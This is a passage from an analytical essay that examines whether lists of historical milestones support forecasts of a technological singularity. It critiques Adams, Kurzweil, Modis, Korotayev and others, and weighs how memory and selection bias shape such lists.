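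That result bears on how writers present acceleration. Urban's estimates of the time between two equally shocking changes fall from more than ten thousand years to 265, and people may find a falling series easier to continue than a rising curve of progress. But if his guesses about the two intervals are wrong, readers who continue the series correctly will still reach a wrong conclusion.

One weakness of the early experiments is that five numbers do not determine a curve. The five values in the example also fit a polynomial, a sum of powers of time up to the fourth, which reaches only 4,353 in 1980. Someone who gave that answer would look badly biased, even though their curve fit every value they had seen. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that people do continue series as polynomials, and that this explained another researcher's results better than Wagenaar's formula. Hamann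 (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, uses Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment as a case study of flawed research. By then, other researchers had cited the experiment at least 320 times.

Low guesses can also be sensible. Many things that grow exponentially at first follow a logistic curve and later level off, so experience gives people reason to expect a slowdown. *Intuition and exponential growth* notes that exponential models fit real processes "at least for some periods of time". Timmers and Wagenaar tried to rule out this caution by telling students to suppose that nothing would stop the trend, but people may find that hard.

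The coronavirus pandemic allowed a better test, because people's guesses could be compared with real figures. Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to guess the number of cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. The average guesses formed almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7 per cent. The respondents were guessing about the recent past, so they weren't allowing for a future slowdown. They may simply not have followed the news closely, though that alone wouldn't obviously produce a straight line.

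The scale of a graph also affects people's predictions, though in a complicated way. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment in which 122 people each predicted the course of an epidemic from 20 graphs. They underestimated growth most on a linear scale and when the epidemic was well advanced. Their predictions were closer to the target on a logarithmic scale.

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that participants read values from linear graphs with about 90 per cent accuracy but did much worse with logarithmic ones, partly because they treated the small marks on the axis as evenly spaced. When participants compared two curves and predicted their future growth, about 40 per cent of those with linear graphs chose wrongly, and those with logarithmic graphs did better. On another question, people underestimated growth with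 the linear scale and overestimated it with the logarithmic one. A short mathematics lesson reduced the difficulties with both scales, according to *Highlights in psychology*, an editorial that summarizes the study.

These graphs plotted the number of cases on a logarithmic scale and time on a linear one, so results from them don't show how well people read charts that plot years on a logarithmic scale, as many milestone charts do.

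People are also too confident in their estimates. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, paid participants according to their performance and found that they still greatly overestimated their own accuracy. This gives some support to Urban's warning that a sense of what is normal is a poor guide to the future. But the experiments concern growth known to be exponential, because the researchers made it so or knew the outcome. They don't show whether technology follows such a curve, or for how much longer it will.

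### Do timelines change what people expect?

Researchers could test directly whether compressed timelines affect readers' expectations. They could show one group Earth's history compressed into a year, a second group the same dates in ordinary years and a third group no dates, and then ask everyone how much they expect the world to change in the next 50 years. They could also show another group the history of farming compressed into a day. If the Earth-year group expected much more change than the farming group, the difference would come from the presentation, because the industrial era is equally old in both timelines. No such experiment has turned up, although one may exist.

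Related evidence suggests that a few minutes of explanation can change people's views. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* summarizes two more experiments on the pandemic by Lammers and colleagues. Participants who worked through the growth in small arithmetical steps improved their estimates and supported social distancing more than the control group did. However, they had learned how something grows when its doubling time is known, and a compressed timeline doesn't include a doubling time.

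A study of countries comes closer to showing how a long past affects beliefs about the future. Hershfield, Bang and Weber (2014), in *National Differences in Environmental Concern and Performance Are Predicted by Country Age*, started from a rule of thumb called Gott's principle. If the present is equally likely to be any moment in something's life, the best rough estimate of how much longer it will last is how long it has already lasted. They expected people in older countries to foresee a longer national future and therefore to take better care of the environment. Older countries did have better environmental records in data from 131 countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Boost Concern for the Environment, Emphasize a Long Future*.

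Old countries differ from young ones in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that people reason like this. According to a summary by NYU Stern, the business school where Hershfield worked at the time, describing a country as long-established may also lead people to act in more environmentally friendly ways. A test of compressed timelines would also look for an effect of how someone presents the past.

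The rule does not support predictions of imminent change, because readers who applied it to the industrial era would expect another 250 years of industry.

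## From lists of milestones to a date for the singularity

To turn a list of past events into a forecast, someone dates the events, measures the gap from each one to the next, plots the gaps against the ages of the events, fits a curve to the points and extends it into the future. If the gaps shrink fast enough, infinitely many events fit before a certain year, which some writers take as the date of a technological singularity.

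### Henry Adams and the law of squares

The American historian Henry Adams tried something similar in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He measured progress by the power people got from coal, which he thought had doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905, halved it for each earlier decade and got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

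Adams had no such figures for earlier centuries. For the eighteenth he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years, and said the period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". So he assumed that the doubling time had fallen, but his nineteenth-century figures show steady exponential growth. Extending that growth, he predicted that every American who lived into the year 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". Ten more doublings during the twentieth century would have multiplied the world's power by about a thousand, but world energy use rose roughly tenfold.

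Adams gave more exact dates in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909). He borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, in which ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and divided the history of human thought into phases too. He proposed that thought moves in each phase at the square of its average speed in the phase before, so each phase would last the square root of the previous phase's length. He started with the period from 1600 to 1900, which he called the Mechanical Phase.

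| Phase | Length in years | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300² = 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | √300, or about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | √17.5, or about 4 | 1921 |

Adams calculated that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He also tried giving the Mechanical Phase another hundred years. It would then last 400 years, the Electric Phase 20 and the Ethereal Phase about four and a half. This moves the final date to about 2025.

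In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) count Adams as an overlooked forerunner of the singularity idea. They write that he expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In Adams's essay, that phrase describes the whole twentieth century. He was also less certain than they suggest, because he thought the last phase might instead lead into a very long stationary period.

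The main problem with his series is that its dates depend on the unit of time used to take the square root. Three hundred years are 30 decades, and the square root of 30 is about 5.5, so counting in decades would end the Electric Phase in 1955. Three hundred years are also 3,600 months, with a square root of 60, so counting in months would end it in 1905, four years before Adams wrote. The series also never converges on a date. Adams stopped at the fourth phase, which lasts four years, but the next phases would last 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and later ones would approach one year each.

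### Kurzweil's countdown chart

Kurzweil avoided the problem with units by comparing each gap with the age of the event before it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted major events in the history of life and technology on a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis gives the time since each event and the vertical axis gives the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line. The gaps range from about two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

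Kurzweil treats the chart as evidence for his "law of accelerating returns". In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), a short statement of the law, he argues that evolution uses the methods developed at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress "increases exponentially over time". He counts technology as part of this process because evolution produced the humans who make it.

However, the law and the chart describe different curves. An exponential rate of progress never becomes infinite, so the law doesn't give a date. The line on the chart has a slope of about one, which means that each gap is a roughly constant share of the event's age. If the share is a half, an event 1,000 years ago had a successor 500 years later. If the line is extended to yesterday, an event that happened then had a successor twelve hours later. Milestones therefore become infinitely frequent on the date the chart is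 drawn, whether that is in 1905 or 2005.

The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, and the writer Kevin Kelly used the result against Kurzweil. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He would extend a straight line only on a chart with a linear time axis.

Kurzweil gets his date for the singularity, 2045, from trends in computing, not from the countdown chart. He estimates that the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. A threshold of a million or a trillion would give a different year. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he adds that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. Such growth reaches any threshold sooner, but it still doesn't reach infinity.

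Some of Kurzweil's examples do produce a singularity. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, by the historian Bess, takes literally a passage in which progress doubles in 14 years, then in seven more, and so on. As in Yudkowsky's example of the chip designers, the intervals keep halving, and they never add up to more than 28 years. This is certainly not exponential growth, and Bess considers it absurd.

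### Modis's 28 milestones

Kurzweil's book also includes charts based on data from the physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks the same data indicate a slowdown. In 2002 Modis combined lists of major events from thirteen sources, including Sagan's calendar, a list by the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and one that Modis wrote with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. Events from different lists formed clusters, and Modis averaged the dates in each cluster to get 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

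The table shows some of the milestones, as Modis reprinted them in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), and the gaps between them.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth forms, life begins | 4 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
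| Modern humans | 106,000 | 70,200 | 66% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | | |

The gaps range from 1.9 billion years down to 45 years, but the last column stays fairly steady. In the full list, 22 of the 27 gaps are between 40 and 70 per cent of the event's age.

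Averaging leads to some odd dates. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears at 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late, because it shares a cluster with the first primates. The invention of agriculture appears at 19,200 years ago, well before the first known farms. A mistaken label doesn't affect the curve, which depends only on the dates.

Modis doesn't fit his curve directly to the gaps. He first converts them into amounts of complexity, by which he means roughly how hard the world is to describe. He defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Rearranging gives

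Δ*C* = *I* ÷ Δ*T*

where Δ*C* is the complexity added, *I* is the importance and Δ*T* is the time to the next milestone. Modis then assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important, which allows him to set *I* to 1. The industrial revolution adds 1 ÷ 123, or about 0.008 units, and the cluster around modern physics adds 1 ÷ 50, or 0.02.

By this rule, a milestone added more complexity the sooner the next one followed. Modis later counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years earlier than he had expected the next one. This raised the complexity he assigned to the Internet, although nothing about the Internet in 1995 had changed. His Δ*C* is best read as a measure of how frequent milestones are, since he has no separate measurement of complexity.

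### Why the gaps pile up

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up a different list, with 20 entries that run from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc around 1990. Many are crises or revolutions, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs and the beginning of the Middle Ages.

In 2020 the social scientist Andrey Korotayev re-analysed both lists. A chart that measures ages from the present puts the pile-up at the present, as Drum's extension showed. Korotayev instead looked for the year that made the points fit a hyperbola best. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the two fitted curves:

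Modis's list: *ρ* = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − *t*)

Panov's list: *ρ* = 1.886 ÷ (2027 − *t*)

Here *ρ* is the rate of change, in milestones per year, and *t* is the calendar year, negative for years BC. The term in brackets is the number of years left until the finite-time singularity, in 2029 or 2027. The numerator determines what fraction of that time passes before the next milestone.

Modis dates the industrial revolution to 1777, 252 years before 2029. The rate at that point was therefore 2.054 ÷ 252 milestones per year, or one every 123 years. The next milestone on his list came 123 years later, in 1900. The formula gives a gap of 63 years from 1900 and 38 years from 1950, while the actual gaps were 50 and 45 years.

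Under this formula, each gap uses up 1 ÷ 2.054, or about 49 per cent, of the remaining time. After one more milestone 51 per cent remains, after two 26 per cent, and after ten about a tenth of 1 per cent. Some time remains after any finite number of milestones, so infinitely many fit before 2029. Starting from Modis's last milestone in 1995, the next ones fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027, and then several come within a year or so.

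Gaps that shrink in proportion to the time left always pile up like this. If each gap takes up a fraction 1 ÷ *c* of the remaining time, the fraction of the original time left after *n* milestones is (1 − 1 ÷ *c*)ⁿ. This approaches zero as *n* grows, so the gaps add up to exactly the time left at the start.

The good fit over billions of years provides little information about the date of the singularity. Moving that date by 30 years makes no visible difference to a gap of a million years, so nearly all the information comes from the last few milestones, and the estimate is sensitive to them. Suppose someone had taken the two most recent gaps on Modis's list, assumed that later gaps would keep shrinking in the same ratio, and added them up. In 1777 this would have given a singularity in 1948. In 1900 it would have given 1978, in 1950 it would have given 1984, and in 1995, after two gaps of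 almost equal length, it would have given 2400. Korotayev's fits use all the gaps and are steadier, but the distant milestones still add little information about the date.

The two separately compiled lists give dates only two years apart, but they include many of the same events, such as the Cambrian explosion, writing, the fall of Rome and the printing press. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

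Korotayev takes the date as a sign that the long acceleration is about to end and that change will then slow down, not that milestones will become infinitely frequent. The formula provides no way to choose between his view and Kurzweil's, because it has no values after 2029.

### A model built on combinations

Bellina and colleagues tried to explain why milestones might follow such a curve. Their model comes from the theory of the adjacent possible, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed with others. New things arise as combinations of existing ones, so every new thing adds to what people or nature can make next.

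The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Three elements can form seven groups, counting three singles, three pairs and one group of all three. Ten elements can form 1,023, and twenty can form over a million. Large combinations are harder to achieve, so the model gives a group of *i* elements the weight *αⁱ*, where *α* is between 0 and 1. The weights of all the groups that *M* elements can form add up to roughly (1 + *α*)ᴹ. If new elements appear at a rate proportional to this total, each new element multiplies the rate by 1 + *α*.

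In continuous time, this becomes d*ρ*/d*t* = *βρ*², where *β* is the natural logarithm of 1 + *α*. This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, and its solution is *ρ* = (1 ÷ *β*) ÷ (*t*\* − *t*), where *t*\* is the date of the singularity. Korotayev's 2.054 is therefore 1 ÷ *β*. The rate follows a hyperbola in this model, whereas the population itself does in the well-known 1960 formula for world population.

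The model shows that combining old things can produce the curve, but not that this is what happened. Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so they count every combination. It is unclear what combining two milestones, such as the Cambrian explosion and the fall of Rome, would mean. They also apply the model to American patents, which combine existing technologies more literally. The number of patents has grown exponentially, without a singularity, because the number of technologies available to combine has grown only steadily.

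Their own fits put the singularity in 2058 for Modis's milestones, give or take 18 years, and in 2016 for Panov's, give or take three. 2016 had already passed when they published. They conclude that the result depends heavily on where a list ends. They also mistakenly count Modis's ages back from 2020, when he counts from 2000, so 2058 should be about 2038.

They then argue that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. Real milestones arrive one by one, and an equation that moves forward in fixed steps, say a year at a time, gives a finite value after any finite number of steps. Their step-by-step version puts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065, or in 2025 and 2045 with the slip corrected. In either case, the later milestone comes after the supposed singularity.

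This is right for steps of a fixed length, but in their forecast each step lasts until the next milestone, and each gap is about two-thirds as long as the one before. From 1995 the corrected gaps are about 30, 20, 13 and 9 years. Because they shrink by a constant ratio, they add up to a finite total, so the milestones converge around 2083. This version therefore postpones the singularity by 45 years but doesn't remove it. Removing it would require a minimum gap between milestones, perhaps because people need some minimum time to invent and adopt anything.

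### Modis's case for a slowdown

Modis fits a logistic curve to the accumulated complexity, so the complexity added by each milestone rises, peaks and then falls. The gaps between milestones shrink to a minimum and then grow again.

Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, claims that every exponential curve in a real growth process is part of some logistic curve. He argues that by the time growth begins to look explosive, it has covered up to about 13 per cent of the way to its ceiling. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) concludes that growth has only about a factor of ten left. Physical limits make some ceiling very likely, but they don't show that it is near. The early part of a logistic curve looks the same whether the ceiling is ten times higher or a million times higher.

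Physics gives Modis another reason to expect the complexity of the human world to rise and then fall as disorder increases. Cream poured into coffee follows a similar pattern. The two layers are easy to describe at first, the swirls that follow are complicated, and the mixed liquid is simple again. But a cup of coffee is close to a closed system, while the Earth constantly takes in sunlight and gives off heat. Modis himself describes the world of his milestones as an open system. Even if complexity must eventually fall, the comparison with coffee doesn't show when that would happen.

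That leaves the milestones themselves. In Modis's original analysis, a logistic and an exponential curve fitted them about equally well except at the last point. The exponential curve put the Internet about 29 years after the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, when the real gap was 45. A single gap therefore did most of the work of choosing between two very different futures:

| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
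|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

The dates forecast by the exponential curve crowd together because Modis plots complexity against the number of the milestone, not the year. If each milestone adds about twice as much complexity as the last, each gap between milestones is about half as long as the last. Plotted against the year, complexity follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2021 or 2022. When Modis checked the forecasts in 2022, he had seen none of the five milestones due under the exponential curve. Their absence is good evidence against that curve, but weaker evidence against Korotayev's, under which fewer milestones were due by then.

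The logistic curve had not yet been tested, since its next milestone was due in 2033. Modis suggested that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields might count as that milestone. He also noted that Boyer's list had included two future milestones without dates. In the first, humans devastate other species and the environment, and in the second they disappear.

### AI as the latest milestone

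Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies the milestone as the emergence of AI, which he dates to 2023 and considers comparable in importance to the Internet or the printing press. That date is 14 years later than the exponential curve predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic one, so neither forecast was very accurate.

For the new analysis, he kept only human history, starting with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago. He collected 128 events from the lists by Sagan, by Boyer, and by himself and Schwartz, along with 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he edited, and a few suggestions from other scientists. He sorted them into time bins that become wider further back and took the peaks as 14 milestones. The wider bins make it hard to separate old events that happened close together, so the method favours longer gaps in the distant past. A second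 version uses only the 56 events that appear at least twice in the data.

The new logistic curves peak just before the fourteenth milestone, AI. On these curves, the next milestone of similar importance comes in 2052 using all the events and in 2050 using the 56, and the one after that comes in 2092 and 2085, respectively. Modis thinks the next milestone might combine advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The height of the peak implies that successive milestones can never come less than about 26 years apart.

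From the Renaissance onwards, the gaps in the list are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. Each is shorter than the one before, but the first two steps cut the gap by more than half each time, and the later ones cut it by less. At the earlier rate, the last two gaps would have been about 23 and 10 years. This is some evidence that the acceleration has weakened, but the projected turn towards longer gaps comes entirely from the choice of a logistic curve.

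Whether AI fits the curve also depends on when it became a milestone. Modis dates a milestone to when society began to feel its impact. Dating AI instead to 2012, when neural networks first clearly won a major image-recognition contest, would put it only 17 years after the Internet, well below the 26 that the curve allows. Another advance within the next decade or two would also count heavily against the curve, if people could agree that it was as important as AI.

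Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-shaped curves. As Fisher and Severini describe his view, each technology grows exponentially and then levels off, but another builds on it and takes over. This produces "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, which together make an exponential. In computing, for example, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors.

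This answers Modis's general argument well, because a ceiling for one technology needn't be a ceiling for its successors. It is less effective against his milestone curve, which already covers many technologies in succession. It also depends on suitable successors continuing to arrive in time, which past replacements don't guarantee.

Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of him, attributes the same dates to him. Modis expects the rate of change to be falling by then. Both Kurzweil and Modis rely on milestones becoming more closely spaced towards the present, though Modis concedes that some of this pattern may come from how people remember the past.

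## Whether milestones crowd together in history or in memory

Every list of milestones depends on what someone chose to include. People know more about recent events than about distant ones, so they may list more of them. If they do, the gaps between milestones will shrink towards the present whether or not change accelerated. Under one simple assumption about how people choose milestones, even a history that never accelerated would produce the straight line on Kurzweil's chart.

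### The one-over-age model

Suppose that one important event happened every year for the last 10,000 years, and that all of them mattered equally. A list-maker includes each event with a probability inversely proportional to its age, say 1.5 ÷ *a* for an event *a* years ago. An event from a century ago has a 1.5 per cent chance of making the list, and one from 10,000 years ago has a hundredth of that. The expected number of entries between two ages is roughly

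1.5 × ln(older age ÷ younger age)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only the ratio of the ages matters. The list will therefore have about 3.5 entries from between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, 3.5 from between 1,000 and 100, and 3.5 from between 100 and 10. The first period had a hundred times as many important events as the last, but nobody could tell this from the list.

The simplest version has one entry for each factor of ten. The table gives the dates of these entries for an observer in 2026 and an observer in 1500.

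| Age of the event | Date, for an observer in 2026 | Date, for an observer in 1500 | Years to the next entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | About 8000 BC | About 8500 BC | 9,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1026 | 500 | 900 |
| 100 years | 1926 | 1400 | 90 |
| 10 years | 2016 | 1490 | |

Each gap is 90 per cent of the age of the event before it, so plotting gaps against ages on two logarithmic axes gives a straight line with a slope of one. The ages and gaps are the same for the observers in 1500 and 2026, so their charts are identical, and milestones seem about to become infinitely frequent in both years.

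The lists differ, however. The observer in 2026 keeps only one event between 8000 BC and 1926, and drops those of 1400 and 1490, which looked like turning points in 1500.

If milestones were really accelerating towards a fixed date, a chart of the gaps between them would have looked different in 1500 than it does today. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) fits a formula to Modis's milestones in which each gap takes up about 49 per cent of the time left until 2029. In 1500 there were 529 years left, so the chart would have shown gaps shrinking through ancient history and levelling off at about 260 years for recent events.

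### The view from 1800

Kevin Kelly made the point about the observer's date on his blog, The Technium, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He claims that any graph with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity at time zero, which is always now. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, Kelly says, he too would have concluded that the singularity was happening at that moment. (Franklin had been dead for ten years by then, but any other list-maker would do.)

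Kelly also reproduces drawings by Philip Winston that extend a rising curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that had looked vertical flattens out and a new vertical part appears at the end. The drawings illustrate a separate illusion, in which any exponential curve plotted on a linear scale looks steep at its end.

The claim about "any" graph is too strong. If milestones had come every 50 years throughout history, and someone had listed them all, the chart would be a flat line at 50 years, so we can learn something about the list from a sloping line. Whether Franklin's chart would have matched Kurzweil's depends on which events Franklin would have chosen, and Kelly doesn't examine any list from Franklin's time. If Franklin had applied Modis's standards, and Korotayev's formula is right, his chart would have levelled off at about 110 years.

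So Kelly's argument works against anyone who uses the chart to date the singularity, but it doesn't disprove that history has accelerated. Kurzweil replied that these graphs are only meant to show that there has been acceleration. The one-over-age model is a more serious problem for him, because it could produce the same graphs even if there had been no acceleration.

### Equal memory for unequal periods

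The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, suggests why people might choose events in this way. Individuals and societies may devote the same amount of memory to each successively longer stretch of the past, so events between two and four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as those between four and eight. That puts equal numbers of entries into each doubling of age, which is the one-over-age model. Schmidhuber thinks this might explain why there have always been prophets who believed that the end was near.

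He imagines a historian in 1525. Printing had come to Europe in about 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the next would be 12 years, then 6, then 3, and so on. These would add up to 24 years, so history would converge in 1540.

Schmidhuber invented this historian and chose the three events to fit. With the more usual dates of 1450, 1492 and 1517, the gaps are 42 and 25 years, and the same method gives 1554. But any three events whose gaps shrink will produce a date, and a historian in 1525 could have chosen from plenty of other recent events, which Schmidhuber notes people have mostly forgotten since.

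He had made his own list before he raised this doubt. It places major developments at 512, 256 and 128 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, halving each time down to half a lifetime. Writing falls at 64 lifetimes (about 3100 BC), the post-war world at one lifetime (1960), and the personal computer and the Web at half a lifetime (2000). He allows each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent".

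The entry for eight lifetimes, or the year 1400, shows how much freedom this leaves. It covers both the height of the Mongol Empire and the Reformation, which were more than 200 years apart. Each misses 1400 by nearly twice the allowed error. Schmidhuber warns readers to treat the list with some skepticism. He was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence, so he may have noticed patterns that suit this wish and ignored others.

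### Why the date falls in the near future

The one-over-age model predicts that milestones pile up at the date the list is made. Korotayev's dates are later, at 2029 for Modis's list, published in 2002, and 2027 for Panov's, published in 2003. A small change to the model would explain the difference. List-makers might hesitate over the newest events because, as Schmidhuber (2007) points out in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance.

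To allow for this, let the density of entries be proportional to 1 ÷ (*a* + *c*), where *c* is a number of years that represents their caution. For a list made in the year *L*, an event in the year *t* has the age *L* − *t*, so the density becomes

constant ÷ (*L* + *c* − *t*)

This has the same form as Korotayev's hyperbola, with a singularity in the year *L* + *c*. A delay of 27 years gives 2029 for Modis, and a delay of 24 years gives 2027 for Panov. Waiting about a generation before calling something a milestone seems reasonable, though these two values fit only because they come from the dates they are meant to explain. If this account is right, a similar list made in 2050 would give a singularity in the 2070s.

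If milestones crowd together only in memory, there is also no need to explain why an acceleration billions of years old should end within 30 years of the first attempts to fit a curve to it. That timing may be less of a coincidence than it looks, though, because only a society with many scholars and good records would make such an attempt, and such societies came late.

Korotayev's formula fits Modis's list with an *R*² of 0.999, meaning it accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rate. This is weaker evidence for a law of history than it seems, because the gaps vary enormously, from billions of years to decades. On logarithmic scales, *R*² would still be above 0.99 if every gap missed the line by a factor of 1.5. Any process that keeps each gap at roughly half the age of the event would fit about as well, whether it operates in history or in the minds of list-makers.

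### Merged, unequal and lost events

Combining old events into one milestone also lengthens the early gaps. The shorter version of Modis's 2025 list does this by grouping events into time bins that widen toward the past and turning each bin into one milestone. If every bin contained at least one event, the milestones would be further apart further back in time, even if the events were evenly spread.

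He lists the invention of agriculture and the first cities as one milestone, although the first large cities came several thousand years after the first farms. He lists nuclear energy and the Internet, which are 46 years apart, as two. He also merges recent events, counting electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane as one milestone.

The milestones may also differ in importance. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, calls treating them as equally important a simplification, but defends it because he selected only milestones transformative enough to reshape later human development. He describes the whole approach as a heuristic indicator rather than a precise measure.

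His results depend heavily on that assumption, because it makes shorter gaps imply more complexity in his formula. One could just as well hold complexity constant, which would make a milestone's importance proportional to the gap after it. Fire would then score 400,000, the Renaissance 287, and the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor 46. Ranking fire that far above printing is absurd, but the dates are consistent with a milder version in which recent milestones are less important than earlier ones.

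Lost records create another bias. For the period before writing, archaeologists depend on what survives in the ground. The first four milestones on Modis's list are fire, the emergence of *Homo sapiens* with speech, the earliest burials and the earliest rock art. All except speech left ash, bones or pigment. New kinds of song, kinship or basket might have changed people's lives a great deal but left nothing that archaeologists can date. Unlike forgetting, this bias can't be corrected by asking better-read experts.

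Population growth, unlike these biases, could make milestones truly more frequent. A century with 5 million people alive contains half a billion person-years, and one with 8 billion people contains 800 billion. If every milestone took the same number of person-years to produce, milestones would come 1,600 times as often in the second century, even though people would be no more inventive. Milestones would stop becoming more frequent if the population stopped growing.

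Modis suggests a link between complexity and population growth. He finds that the annual increase in world population peaked in 1997 and that his curve for complexity follows it by 23 to 25 years, about the time a newborn takes to grow up and contribute. He says this doesn't prove causation. It is weak evidence even for a link, since choosing the right delay will line up the peaks of any two single-peaked curves.

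### Whether fifteen lists are fifteen witnesses

Kurzweil answers that his straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". He plotted fifteen lists on one chart, including Sagan's calendar and lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the biochemist Paul Boyer. The points scatter because the lists include different events and give different dates for the same event, but they follow the same trend.

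This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't rule out the one-over-age model, under which every list-maker would produce the same line. If fifteen people make unrelated errors, averaging their answers shrinks the typical error to about a quarter of its size, but it doesn't reduce an error that they all make. Schmidhuber points out that all of Kurzweil's historians are contemporaries, so they may share a bias.

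The fifteen lists are also not independent. Two are by Modis, and the later one appears to be his 28 canonical milestones, which he derived by combining other lists. One of the remaining sources, a book edited by Göran Burenhult, covers human origins only up to 10,000 BC. According to Modis, most of the lists he used in 2002 did not extend into the twentieth century. Those lists can support a claim about the distant past, but the evidence for recent crowding, on which any forecast depends, comes from only a few lists.

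Panov's list provides a better check. Panov in Moscow and Modis in Geneva both told Korotayev that they had worked at almost the same time without knowing of each other. Korotayev says they used entirely different sources, so copying is unlikely. But both were physicists writing around 2000, and their sources were modern accounts of the same past. A list made independently in 1800 would have been much more informative than another made in 2003.

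Modis emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences to seek outside judges for his newer list. The two laureates he credits with new contributions, along with two other scientists, saw his list first and each suggested one or two additions, which Modis took as tacit approval. The events from ChatGPT aren't independent either, since it learned from what other people had written. Keeping only repeated events, as his shorter list does, favours events that present-day writers agree on.

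### Whether the greatest milestones survive

Modis has considered the objection since at least 2002, when he wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that personal biases might affect such lists. He put it more strongly in a chapter of a 2012 book on the singularity. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and should have been on his list. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He suggested that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". Modis says the book's editor objected vehemently to the passage, but it stayed in.

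Modis now thinks there is some truth in this, but gives two reasons why it doesn't undermine his results. First, if someone selects only the few most important milestones in 700,000 years, their importance should still be recognized long afterwards. Second, the shape of his fitted curve depends mostly on the six most recent milestones, which date from the Renaissance onwards, and people are unlikely to have forgotten anything so important in so short a time.

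The first reason would be more convincing if list-makers agreed on the great milestones of prehistory. Schmidhuber includes the bow and arrow, which he credits with a revolution in hunting, but Modis doesn't. Modis includes the earliest burials and rock art, which Schmidhuber leaves out. They agree much more about writing and printing. The lists have so few entries before farming that one or two disagreements considerably change the gaps between early milestones.

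The second reason addresses forgetting, but people may remember everything important since the Renaissance and still exaggerate what happened in their own lifetimes. It also makes the curve much less impressive. If the earlier milestones hardly affect its shape, the 700,000 years of data amount to five or six gaps, fitted with a curve that has three adjustable constants.

Modis also argues that recent decades probably contain no unrecognized milestones, since people saw the importance of the Internet and AI instantly. But he dates a milestone to when society began to feel its impact, and by then people have usually noticed it. A milestone dated to its discovery can go unrecognized for decades. Mendel published his work on heredity in 1866, and hardly any biologists took it up until 1900.

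Even allowing for selection, the pace of technological change has surely increased over the long term. Early humans made much the same kind of stone hand axe for over a million years, and archaeologists would have found any factories from that time. But selection could easily hide whether the pace is still rising or rose with industrialization and has been level since.

### How to tell history from memory

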